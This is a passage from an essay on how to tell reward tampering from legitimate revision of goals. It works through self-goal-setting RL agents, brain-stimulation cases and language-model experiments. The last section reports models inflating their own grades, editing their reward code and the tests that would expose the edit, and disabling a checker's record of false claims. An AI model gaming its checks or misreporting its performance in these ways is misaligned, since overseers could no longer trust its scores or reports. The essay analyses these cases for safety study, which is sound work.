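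But some tampering passes this test. Before the hedonistic agent switches to "return 1", it rates the switch as its best option because it scores its future by the function it will have then. Afterwards it gives itself the maximum score. Weimer's strong-willed researcher is a human example. She approved of her addiction after careful thought, and she still approves because she can no longer think about it properly. Gradual change can also pass if the agent approves of each small step before and after taking it.

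The requirement also rejects some changes that seem legitimate. Suppose a man has been brought up to despise people of another religion and would refuse in disgust if someone offered to make him respect them. He then works alongside some of them for ten years and finds that most of what he had heard about them was false. He comes to respect them, can say why, and would think again if he learned something new. His earlier self would have vetoed the change, but only because of beliefs he later found to be false.

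## A worked case of an artificial agent that sets its own goals

The six tests are easiest to try together on an agent whose code and logs an inspector can read. Autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, are a good case because their designers built them to change goals, so an inspector can't treat every change as a warning sign.

### How an autotelic agent works

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact description, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, paired with a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. In a simple version, the function returns 1 if the block is within a distance ε of the target and 0 otherwise.

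In each cycle, the agent observes its surroundings, picks a goal, acts, and stores what happened. It then scores the attempt with its own scoring function and uses the score to improve its behaviour. The most complete versions also update the scoring function, the rule for picking the next goal, and the way they represent goals. Editing the scoring function can therefore be routine for this kind of agent, although it would be alarming in a chess program.

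If the agent aims for one spot but pushes the block to another, it can reuse the attempt as an example of how to reach the second spot. This common technique resembles cheating, but it is harmless as long as the agent doesn't also record that it reached the first spot.

Some goals are trivial and others impossible, so designers usually add an inner reward to guide the agent's choice of goals. This reward may favour novelty or intermediate difficulty. Colas and colleagues point out that a goal can look moderately difficult only because chance decides the outcome, in which case practice doesn't improve the agent's success. Rewarding learning progress, the change in the agent's success at a goal over time, avoids this problem.

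*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its own goals, built from a small language model. In a text-based world, it chose among 25,000 goals, such as growing a plant or a lion, 80% of which were impossible with the objects available. A second version of the model estimated the agent's chance of success at each goal, now and at an earlier point, and the agent favoured goals where the two estimates differed most. Among the methods that didn't rely on experts to group the goals, only this one reached 90% success in every category. But the environment determined whether the agent had reached a goal, so the agent couldn't make the test easier to pass.

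Other recent systems also leave the test of success to a model. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google's Gemini model sets tasks for an agent in virtual worlds and judges its success. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent writes its own training tasks and the functions that evaluate them. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use language models to write and vary whole reward functions, and train a separate policy on each.

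In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours with no score or assigned task. The agents, called Eko, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A file described Eko as curious and easily bored. The agents stacked blocks into towers, tried bowling and experimented with the island's physics.

### The noisy television

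An older kind of curiosity reward equals the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next, which draws the agent towards things it doesn't yet understand. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this reward in video games in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. One version collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the points as a reward.

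The weakness of rewarding prediction errors is that some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. An agent watching static on a television will keep making errors, and keep earning reward, without learning anything. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the error reward in 1991. His solution that same year was to reward errors that shrink over time.

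Burda and colleagues tested this problem with an agent that had to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze. The agent never reached it without curiosity but usually learned to when curiosity was added. When they then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. An agent can surprise itself by changing the channel, and so earn reward without making progress. This is reward gaming rather than tampering, because the agent does not change the reward function.

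One attempted remedy was to have the agent predict only things it can affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then affect the channel. Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using a simulated car task in which one extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. An agent with this remedy explored 91% of the possible states without the noise and only 13% with it. An agent rewarded for learning progress explored 77% without the noise and 67% with it. But four of the six agents it was compared with explored more than it did when there was no noise, so the better criterion depends partly on how much noise there is in the agent's world.

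### Two rooms and three changes

Suppose an agent can visit either of two rooms. One has a screen of static, where the agent's prediction error always stays at 0.9. The other has puzzles, where its error falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over ten visits, or by 0.06 a visit.

| | Ten visits to the static | Ten visits to the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward for error | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Total reward for the fall in error | 0 | 0.6 |
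| Error afterwards | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The 5.3 is the sum of the errors at the start of each puzzle visit, which fall from 0.80 to 0.26. An agent rewarded for error will watch the static, while one rewarded for reducing its error will do the puzzles. Once its error on the puzzles stops falling, the second agent will need new ones to keep earning reward.

In each puzzle, the agent chooses a target on a table one metre square and tries to push a block to it. Its targets are spread all over the table. It counts a push as successful if the block stops within 2 cm of the target, and it succeeds 30% of the time. It earns a separate reward of 1 for each success. Its designers want it to learn to predict and control as much of its surroundings as it can. It now makes one of three changes.

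- It rewards itself for the fall in prediction error instead of the error.
- It raises the tolerance from 2 cm to 150 cm, which is more than the table's diagonal, so every goal counts as reached.
- It keeps the tolerance at 2 cm but sets only targets it can already hit.

| Test | Error to progress | Looser success test | Only easy goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it change? | The curiosity reward | The success test | The choice of goals |
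| Is the criterion still about the world? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What reasons did it have? | The static taught it nothing | Only a better score | Possibly only a better score |
| Does the change serve earlier ends? | Not the old criterion, but its purpose | No | Not the purpose |
| Did it learn or steer? | Learned, if it tried both rooms fairly | Steered | Depends on whether it tried harder goals |
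| Was the change its own, and can it reconsider? | Yes, if it has a further aim | It can't reconsider | Only if it sometimes tries other goals |

### From error to progress

The agent has rewritten a reward rule, which justifies a closer look but isn't enough to tell whether this is tampering or legitimate revision. The old rule treated error as a sign that there was something to learn, but it gives the agent a reward of 0.9 for each visit to the static even when there isn't. The new rule depends more on whether there is something to learn.

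The agent can't have switched to get a higher score, because the most it can earn per visit falls from 0.9 to 0.06. A better explanation would be that it learned from a log that it was no better at predicting after its hundredth visit to the static than after its first. But this is a reason to switch only if the agent has some further aim, such as making accurate predictions, because the static is ideal for an agent that cares only about error.

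The tests disagree about whether the change serves the agent's earlier ends. The agent loses 3.7 points over ten visits under the old criterion by moving from the static to the puzzles, so an agent that scores changes by its present function would refuse to switch. But the switch is an improvement when judged by the old criterion's purpose, since the agent's error now falls by 0.6 instead of staying constant. The purpose should prevail here because the designers rewarded error only to get the agent to learn.

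*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on whether such a switch works in practice. It used a grid in which half the squares always showed the same pattern and the other half showed a new random one at each visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for error had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half. An agent rewarded for the immediate fall in error averaged 2.94, while one that wandered at random averaged 2.35. Random wandering was unusually effective because the grid had no obstacles.

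Bhaskara and Wang attribute the disappointing result partly to noise in the measure of progress. In the toy example, if the error for static varied between 0.85 and 0.95, two lucky visits could look like progress of 0.10, which is more than a puzzle visit earns. Their own method takes the current error and subtracts an estimate of the error that training cannot remove. This would give the static 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the first puzzle visit 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a difference that noise is less likely to hide. The method reduced the error in their grid to 1.86. An agent could therefore have good reasons for switching to simple progress and still do worse than it would with no curiosity, in which case the switch would be a mistake but not tampering.

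The agent should have given both rooms a fair trial to show that it didn't steer what it learned, since some apparent static may have a pattern that takes a thousand visits to find. The new criterion also creates an opportunity for tampering. If the agent could erase what it had learned about the puzzles, it could earn another 0.6 by relearning it. Counting the erasure as a loss of 0.6 would remove the gain. But Gaven and colleagues use the absolute size of a change so that their agent returns to goals it has forgotten, and an agent rewarded on that measure would also be rewarded for forgetting.

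If the agent made the switch to improve its predictions, it can also reconsider, since poor predictions would still count against the new rule. In 1991, by contrast, Schmidhuber made the switch himself, so the reasoned revision was the designer's rather than the agent's.

### A test that every attempt passes

An agent can have a legitimate reason to change the tolerance. Colas and colleagues describe a reaching agent that treats different levels of precision as separate goals and tracks its progress at each. If the camera can locate the block only to within 3 cm, passing a 2 cm test depends partly on luck, and 4 cm would be more sensible. But the camera's error doesn't justify a tolerance of 150 cm, at which the agent records a success wherever the block stops. The agent also can't learn at that tolerance, because good and bad pushes earn the same reward.

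The agent's temptation to make the change depends on its inner reward. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks what would prevent an agent that chooses its own rewards from making every state blissful. An animal that enjoyed being eaten wouldn't survive long, but this kind of selection does little to protect software. Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals by expected prediction error, the value it can actually expect from pursuing a goal minus the value it currently predicts. If the agent makes everything rewarding, its predictions rise to match and the difference falls to 0.

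The toy agent earns an average of 0.3 per goal with the 2 cm test and 1 per goal with the looser one, so switching to the looser test gains it 0.7 on every goal from then on. If it earned reward only for doing better than it predicted, it would gain 0.7 at first and then nothing. This is good protection as long as the agent can't edit its predictions. If it could reset them to 0.3 before each attempt, it would gain 0.7 every time.

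Bolouri and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, which keeps a reward function only if the policy trained on it scores at least as high on it as every other policy and higher than a random one. With a tolerance of 150 cm, random pushing also succeeds every time, so this safeguard would eliminate the function. *Reward Engine* (2026) requires an agent's self-written checks to pass a test on labelled counterexamples before the agent relies on them. In the toy case, one example of a block 60 cm from its target, labelled as a failure, would be enough to reject the 150 cm tolerance.

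Like the chess player that switched to "return 1", an agent without such a safeguard can't discover its mistake from its own results.

### Goals within easy reach

The agent that sets only easy targets is harder to judge. It hasn't altered the success test, and its successes are real. If someone glued the block to the table, the agent would record failures. Its reward function would also pass the survival rule in Habitats, provided that random pushing did worse. Yet its designers wanted it to get better at controlling the whole table, and it doesn't. Gershman notes that an agent choosing goals purely by value would keep picking the nearest achievable one.

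Giving up goals is often right, though. Most of the goals in Gaven and colleagues' world were impossible, and an agent that kept trying them all would have wasted most of its time. But even an honest agent can give up the wrong goals. Their model classified a few achievable goals as impossible, probably because the agent hadn't finished learning how to grow carnivores. The agent still picked at least a fifth of its goals at random, so it had some chance of discovering the mistake. The toy agent has no such chance if it never sets a target it might miss.

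Poor memory can produce the same behaviour. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that a language-model agent that had to generate its own goals often repeated tasks and failed to identify what was worth storing. An agent may keep setting an easy goal because it has no record of meeting it, which is a fault but not tampering.

In a real example, Eko, one of Cloos and colleagues' agents, threw a ring into the ocean in its fifth hour. It wrote that it would "pivot to something achievable and meaningful", a heart made of blocks in memory of the ring. Eko had put the ring aside only while it was out of reach, though the pivot on its own looks a little like sour grapes. The island reset every hour, which brought the ring back, and Eko later used it as a basketball hoop and found a way to stand inside it.

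From the fifteenth hour onwards, the same agent mostly laid out patterns on the ground, a different one each hour. It is harder to tell whether this was a retreat to easy goals, because nobody had given Eko a score to protect, and the instruction to be curious doesn't determine how difficult its projects should be.

### What the records would have to contain

A log of success rates would not be enough to tell these cases apart. If it showed a rise from 30% to 100%, the cause could be practice, a looser test or easier targets. The other figures in this table are invented.

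| | Practice | Looser test | Only easy goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 30% to 100% | 30% to 100% | 30% to 100% |
| Average distance from the target | 20 cm to 1 cm | 20 cm throughout | 20 cm to 1 cm |
| Where the targets are | Whole table | Whole table | One corner, after the change |
| Final success on 100 fixed targets, with a 2 cm test | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The inspector therefore needs the raw distances, the targets as the agent set them before each attempt, and results on some targets that the agent didn't choose. Cloos and colleagues collected results of the last kind by giving their agents four measurable goals after the thirty hours, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The agents generally outperformed newcomers to the island. When the researchers deleted a technique from an agent's memory files, the agent did worse at the task that required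 that technique. This is good evidence that the agents had learned something useful and hadn't just written that they had.

To judge the switch from rewarding error to rewarding progress, an inspector would also need the error on each visit to each room, dated copies of the old and new reward rules, and the scores the agent forecast under each rule before switching. The version history should show whether the agent or a person made the edit. To judge the easy goals, the inspector would need to know which targets the agent considered and rejected, and whether it had ever tried them.

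An agent's own account is useful when an inspector can compare it with what happened. Cloos and colleagues kept the state of the world, the full transcript and the memory files. Twelve of their thirteen agents had noted a technique for jumping onto high ground, and the position records show that the remaining agent never stepped onto a raised platform. The notes weren't always right, and removing a false belief that an agent had picked up on the island improved its performance.

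### Whose purpose curiosity serves

This case is easier than many because the designers' purpose determines what the curiosity is for. We can call the static a trap because they wanted an agent that learns. If they had wanted a supply of random numbers, the room with the static would have been the right place for the agent, and the switch to progress would have made the agent worse.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the term "proxy teleology" for systems whose criterion of success comes from outside, however sophisticated their reasoning. It proposes an architecture that could select its own successor purposes. To settle a dispute about such a system, an inspector would have to establish what the system itself had been aiming at, rather than ask its designers. Current autotelic agents fall short of this. Colas and colleagues think people ultimately have to evaluate these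 agents subjectively, by whether they find the agents' behaviour interesting.

One could also dispute whether such an agent has reasons at all. Colas and colleagues start from a psychological definition of a goal as a representation of something an organism is committed to approach or avoid, and they translate this into a description and a scoring function. A sceptic could doubt that a distance and a threshold amount to a commitment, and could argue that the agent's record of a hundred useless visits to the static helped cause the switch but only the designers had a reason for it.

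A defender could reply that the agent responds to the same fact that gives the designers their reason. An inspector could test this by giving a copy of the agent a screen with a learnable pattern and seeing whether the copy still switches. The result would show only what the switch depends on, so the sceptic could accept it and still deny that the agent had a reason.

If the sceptic is right, raising the tolerance to 150 cm is still tampering, because tampering requires only that the agent improperly influence how it earns its reward. The switch to progress would still be an improvement by the designers' standard, but it would not be a legitimate revision, because the agent would not have reached it through reasoning of its own.

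## Human cases of people adjusting their own rewards

People plainly have reasons, whereas a sceptic can doubt that an autotelic agent does. People also change their own motives, sometimes for the better and sometimes not, and a few have had a dial that changed how good they felt. Doctors had to decide what to do about these patients, so their cases are a useful check on the six tests. The technology began with experiments on rats.

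### What the rats did

Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, recounts that when Olds began work at McGill, he planned to study a part of the midbrain involved in arousal and was not looking for a reward centre, but the electrode in one rat missed its target. When the rat kept going back to the corner where it had received current, Olds first assumed it was curious. He then found he could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. After starving it for a day, he put it on a T-shaped platform with food at both ends and current halfway along one arm. The rat ran to where it got the current and never went on to the food.

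In their 1954 experiment, Olds and Peter Milner let rats deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that for three hours pressing a lever switched on the current, and for the next half hour it did nothing. The researchers measured the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. According to revision notes from SimpleStudy, rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, responded 75% to 92% of the time with the current on and 6% to 21% with it off. At some other sites rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

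*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a later article, gives hourly rates. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With current, the rate ranged from about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain from the electrified grid to reach the pedal than hungry rats did to reach food.

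Olds's records are less dramatic than the popular story, in which the rats press without rest until they die. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24. The first rat to use a lever pressed about seven more times after Olds cut the current, then went to sleep.

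The rats are also a poor example of tampering. Olds and Milner wired up the lever to see whether rats would press it, so a rat that pressed it broke no condition they had in mind, and it didn't change its criterion either. The experiments do show that even a hungry animal can choose a direct route to reward over food.

### A woman who begged for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known human case, a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she left it at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

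At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but she always soon demanded it back. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, her family finally pressed her to get help. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which is treatment with electrodes implanted in the brain.

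Turning up the dial would have been treatment if she had done it because her back hurt. What she changed is therefore not enough to condemn the act, although forcing the device past its limits is suspicious. Comparing the result with her earlier goals gives a much clearer reason to condemn it, because she lost nearly everything else she had cared about.

Her begging is the most telling evidence because the current left her able to object, at least some of the time. Her disapproval is therefore far better evidence than the approval of a robot that has edited its own ranking of aims. She is closer to Mele's Alice, who could see that she ought to be rid of her desire for heroin but couldn't get rid of it, than to Frankfurt's willing addict, who endorses his addiction.

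### A request to be a little happier

Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had helped a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of ten. Nautilus reports his ratings.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
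|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which both feelings were roughly normal. The next day the patient said he felt fine, but asked for a higher setting because he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He said permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The patient gave in and went home, but he soon stopped coming for check-ups, and the clinic lost touch with him.

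Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, discuss the ethics of such requests. They find no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make even healthy people happier. Their practical objections are that nobody has shown that it benefits people, it can do severe harm, and it is expensive. They also point out that the benefit comes in degrees, since a small change in the settings can turn a healthy good mood into mania. They therefore want doctors to examine how a given mood affects each part of a patient's life.

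Another patient's motives changed with the voltage in the same way. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became overexcited and hypersexual, especially at 3 volts or more. When his doctors lowered the stimulation to 1 volt, the excitement subsided and his sex drive returned to its usual level.

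It is hard to call the German patient's request tampering. He made it openly and accepted the refusal, and wanting to feel better is a legitimate aim. His ratings were also honest, as far as anyone can tell. The best argument against him is that the voltage raised his mood without any good events. At 4 volts he rated his well-being a 10 in a hospital where nothing else good had happened to him. If it stayed at 10 through a divorce, his mood would no longer help him notice that something was wrong. But he had asked to be only a little happier, and we can't tell from one afternoon's ratings at what voltage his mood would stop responding to events. Refusing seems medically reasonable given the risks, but that doesn't mean his reason for asking was bad.

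### Wanting without liking

Psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that being strongly drawn to a reward doesn't necessarily mean enjoying it, so the behavior of the rats and the woman with the dial doesn't show that the current felt wonderful. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), they distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. "Wanting" depends on the brain chemical dopamine and can differ from what a person would say they want. Their theory is that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-responsive to such reminders, so the drug's pull grows although its pleasure doesn't.

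Much of the evidence comes from the facial expressions of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate voluntarily or pursued any other reward, but still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, though they didn't seem to like it more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala in rats whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

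People, too, can want something more than they like it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more. Some people with Parkinson's disease crave their dopamine medication and take much more than prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do. Liking doesn't always fade, though. In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high.

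Researchers still disagree about how much of addiction the incentive-sensitization theory explains. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, defend it against the view that it doesn't cover opioid addiction. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls it useful but incomplete because it neglects frustration. Neither dispute gives much reason to doubt that wanting and liking can separate.

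Because people can want something without enjoying it, persistence alone doesn't show enjoyment. A rat's 7,000 lever presses an hour measure how much it wants the current, but they aren't evidence that it enjoys each one. The woman with the dial did report pleasure, at least at first, but her constant use doesn't show that she still enjoyed it two years later. If she had come to crave the current without enjoying it, she would no longer have been getting the pleasure she was turning the dial for. Even a hedonist, who would see nothing wrong with the experience machine, could object to that.

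An artificial agent that switches its utility function to "return 1" gets its maximum score. People have no single score they can set this way, and it may be easier to give them a craving than a pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain circuits for liking as smaller and more fragile than those for wanting. When someone has changed their own rewards, it therefore makes sense to ask them before each use how good they expect it to be, and afterwards how good it was. A widening gap would suggest that they were no longer getting what they made the change for.

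### Changes that people usually defend

The distinction between wanting and liking also helps explain why a drug that stops a craving seems so different from a dial that creates one. Robinson and Berridge say that the heightened "wanting" can last for years after someone gives up a drug, and can return at the sight of a reminder. A former user has to resist it every time, and a single lapse may lead to a binge. A treatment that weakens this craving reduces a desire that the person already judged they should resist.

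Neurologist Helen Mayberg defends stimulation for severe depression in similar terms. She told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Her first patient, in 2003, felt a sudden calm when the current came on, but it vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg says that the lasting improvement in such patients comes gradually and has nothing to do with euphoria. One patient, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that the treatment would not produce that feeling.

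On this view, treatment differs from wireheading because it removes something bad rather than adding something good. That distinction depends on a disputed theory of depression. Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, believes that the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward system to restore that ability. If he is right, treating depression does involve adding pleasure.

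A better test seems to be whether the patient's feelings respond to events again. Somebody who enjoys nothing can't tell from their mood whether a friend's visit was worth having. If an antidepressant lets them enjoy the visit and still miss the friend afterwards, they can use their mood to judge such things again, whichever theory is correct. A drug that left them equally cheerful about a visit and a bereavement would fail this test, as would one that numbed them to both.

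Doctors also need to watch the signals they rely on. When they adjust a deep brain stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a sudden smile may mean they have found a good setting. But *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* warns that the current itself may produce outward signs of emotion, and that nobody yet knows how well a smile predicts recovery. A doctor who tuned the device for smiles could make a patient smile without relieving the compulsions.

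Treatment for movement disorders is harder to judge because the change in motivation is usually a side effect. Glannon's *Stimulating brains, altering minds* describes a trade-off in which patients move better but their thought and personality may change. In *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, 24 people with Parkinson's disease reported better mood, less anxiety and less apathy with stimulation, which most patients would presumably welcome. Medication can have more worrying effects. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex.

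These figures measure changes in mood and motive, but not how many patients regarded the new motives as their own. Someone who starts gambling while on the tablets might be appalled, or might feel more alive than they had for years. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her stimulation even though it had failed in its purpose of reducing her symptoms.

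A doctor can test a patient's approval of a stimulator setting more than once by turning the current down, asking the patient again and turning it back up. If the patient prefers the higher setting only while it is on, the current may be producing the preference. If they prefer it at both settings, their approval is better evidence. But their judgment at the lower setting may not be neutral either, because they may be too depressed or anxious to see the point of anything.

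### Where the tests and the doctors disagree

Doctors' judgements agree best with the tests about earlier ends and about whether the person can still reconsider. The woman with the dial had lost her family life and couldn't keep to the limits she asked for, and probably no doctor would have called that a successful treatment. Synofzik and colleagues advise examining how a mood affects each part of a patient's life. This is close to the test of earlier ends, but it also covers parts of life the patient had never thought about.

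But doctors also refuse requests for reasons the tests don't cover, such as the danger to the heart or the price of a battery. Synofzik and colleagues add that patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a patient knows more about his own mood than about his heartbeat, though he may know no more than his doctor about how he would cope with four weeks of elation.

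It is hard to tell here whether the person learned something or influenced what they would learn. The German patient had tried 4 volts the day before he asked for more. He may have learned how well he could feel, or the experience may have given him a craving, and he would probably have made the same request either way.

In other cases the change was hardly the patient's project. According to Mind Hacks, in 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a gay man who had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression, then used pleasurable stimulation to try to make him have sex with women. The man had consented, but the implant had been for other purposes and the new aim was Heath's, so it would be wrong to describe any resulting change in the man's desires as his own revision of them.

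These are all single cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Doctors are also more likely to publish unusual cases than ordinary ones. Christen and Müller (2017), in *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, report that more than 130,000 people had received deep brain stimulation by 2017, mostly for movement disorders. Olds and Milner's rats eagerly pressed a lever to stimulate the septal area, but stimulating it doesn't always overwhelm people. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes six patients with severe pain who all tolerated it well, though only one got satisfactory relief. But those studies measured pain, not how hard the patients would have worked for more current.

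A program that can edit its own code can change itself much more precisely than a person can. An electrode affects every cell near its tip but leaves most of the brain alone, so old attachments and doubts can survive and counteract the new craving. The woman with the dial could ask for help because part of her still wanted her old life. A program might remove its old aims in the same edit that raised its score, and the only remaining check would then be somebody else or a record it couldn't alter.

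## What experiments with trained language models show

A large language model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't normally edit its own code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the program makes behaviour more likely if a grader scores it highly. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model. Most experiments test whether a model interferes with scoring that people set up. They are good evidence about tampering, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can revise its own aims.

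### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

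In the control setup, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The two self-grading setups used the same prompts, so any difference between their results comes from whether the grade set the reward.

When the grade Llama gave its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. In the control arrangement, where the grade didn't set the reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so letting the grade set the reward added roughly 0.37. The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because even a decent summary can share few words with the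 reference. Inflation was about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

They also prove a condition under which manipulation is the best policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulative action is always available and always earns an observed reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that manipulates at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the same maximum as the chess player that switches to "return 1". An agent that works honestly for one step and then acts optimally earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − *r* for any γ. If *r* is 0.2, for example, working honestly for a step lowers the agent's expected return from that step onward by at least 0.8.

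An agent that grades itself can meet this condition without neglecting the task, since it can write a good answer and still give itself full marks. Mistral did something like this in arithmetic, answering about 75% of the problems correctly while inflating its grades.

The inflated scores count as tampering if the researchers intended to reward the true quality of the answers. But the inflation could have occurred without any change in the models' aims. Llama may have had some internal sign that its summaries were poor even as it scored them highly, or it may have had no internal assessment of their quality. Training rewarded high scores and so made them more common, which could happen even if a model did not represent the fact that it was being trained.

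Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. They tested only small models and very simple manipulation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar tendency in four games with built-in loopholes, including one about reward tampering and one about self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

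### Interfering with other people's tests

In 2024, researchers had to work quite hard to produce reward tampering in a language model. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that let it game its reward in increasingly serious ways, from political flattery to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that would have exposed the edit.

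By the following year, models were cheating without such training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task set-up to get impossibly high scores.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, comes closer to an agent that rewrites itself. It is a coding agent that edits its own program, tests the new versions and builds further versions from an archive of earlier ones. In one experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop claiming that it had run software tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score without solving the underlying problem, by disabling the record their checker used to detect false claims.

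The agent made the edit itself, but this is weak evidence that its aims changed, because the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine stays fixed and only the code around it changes. The score was the researchers' measure, and there is no sign that the agent had first cared about truthful reports and then stopped. The agent is more like the walker who shakes her pedometer than the one who lowers her target. The researchers could identify the edit because they had kept a history of the agent's versions.

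### Working for the grader or for the user

A model that interferes with a test may be seeking the reward, or it may only have learned a trick that works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish these cases by changing what models believe about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that serves its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

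The researchers separate the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. For the other, they reverse the preferences. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. If *f* is the use of single quotation marks, the measure is

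gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and users don't − rate of *f* when users want *f* and the grader doesn't.

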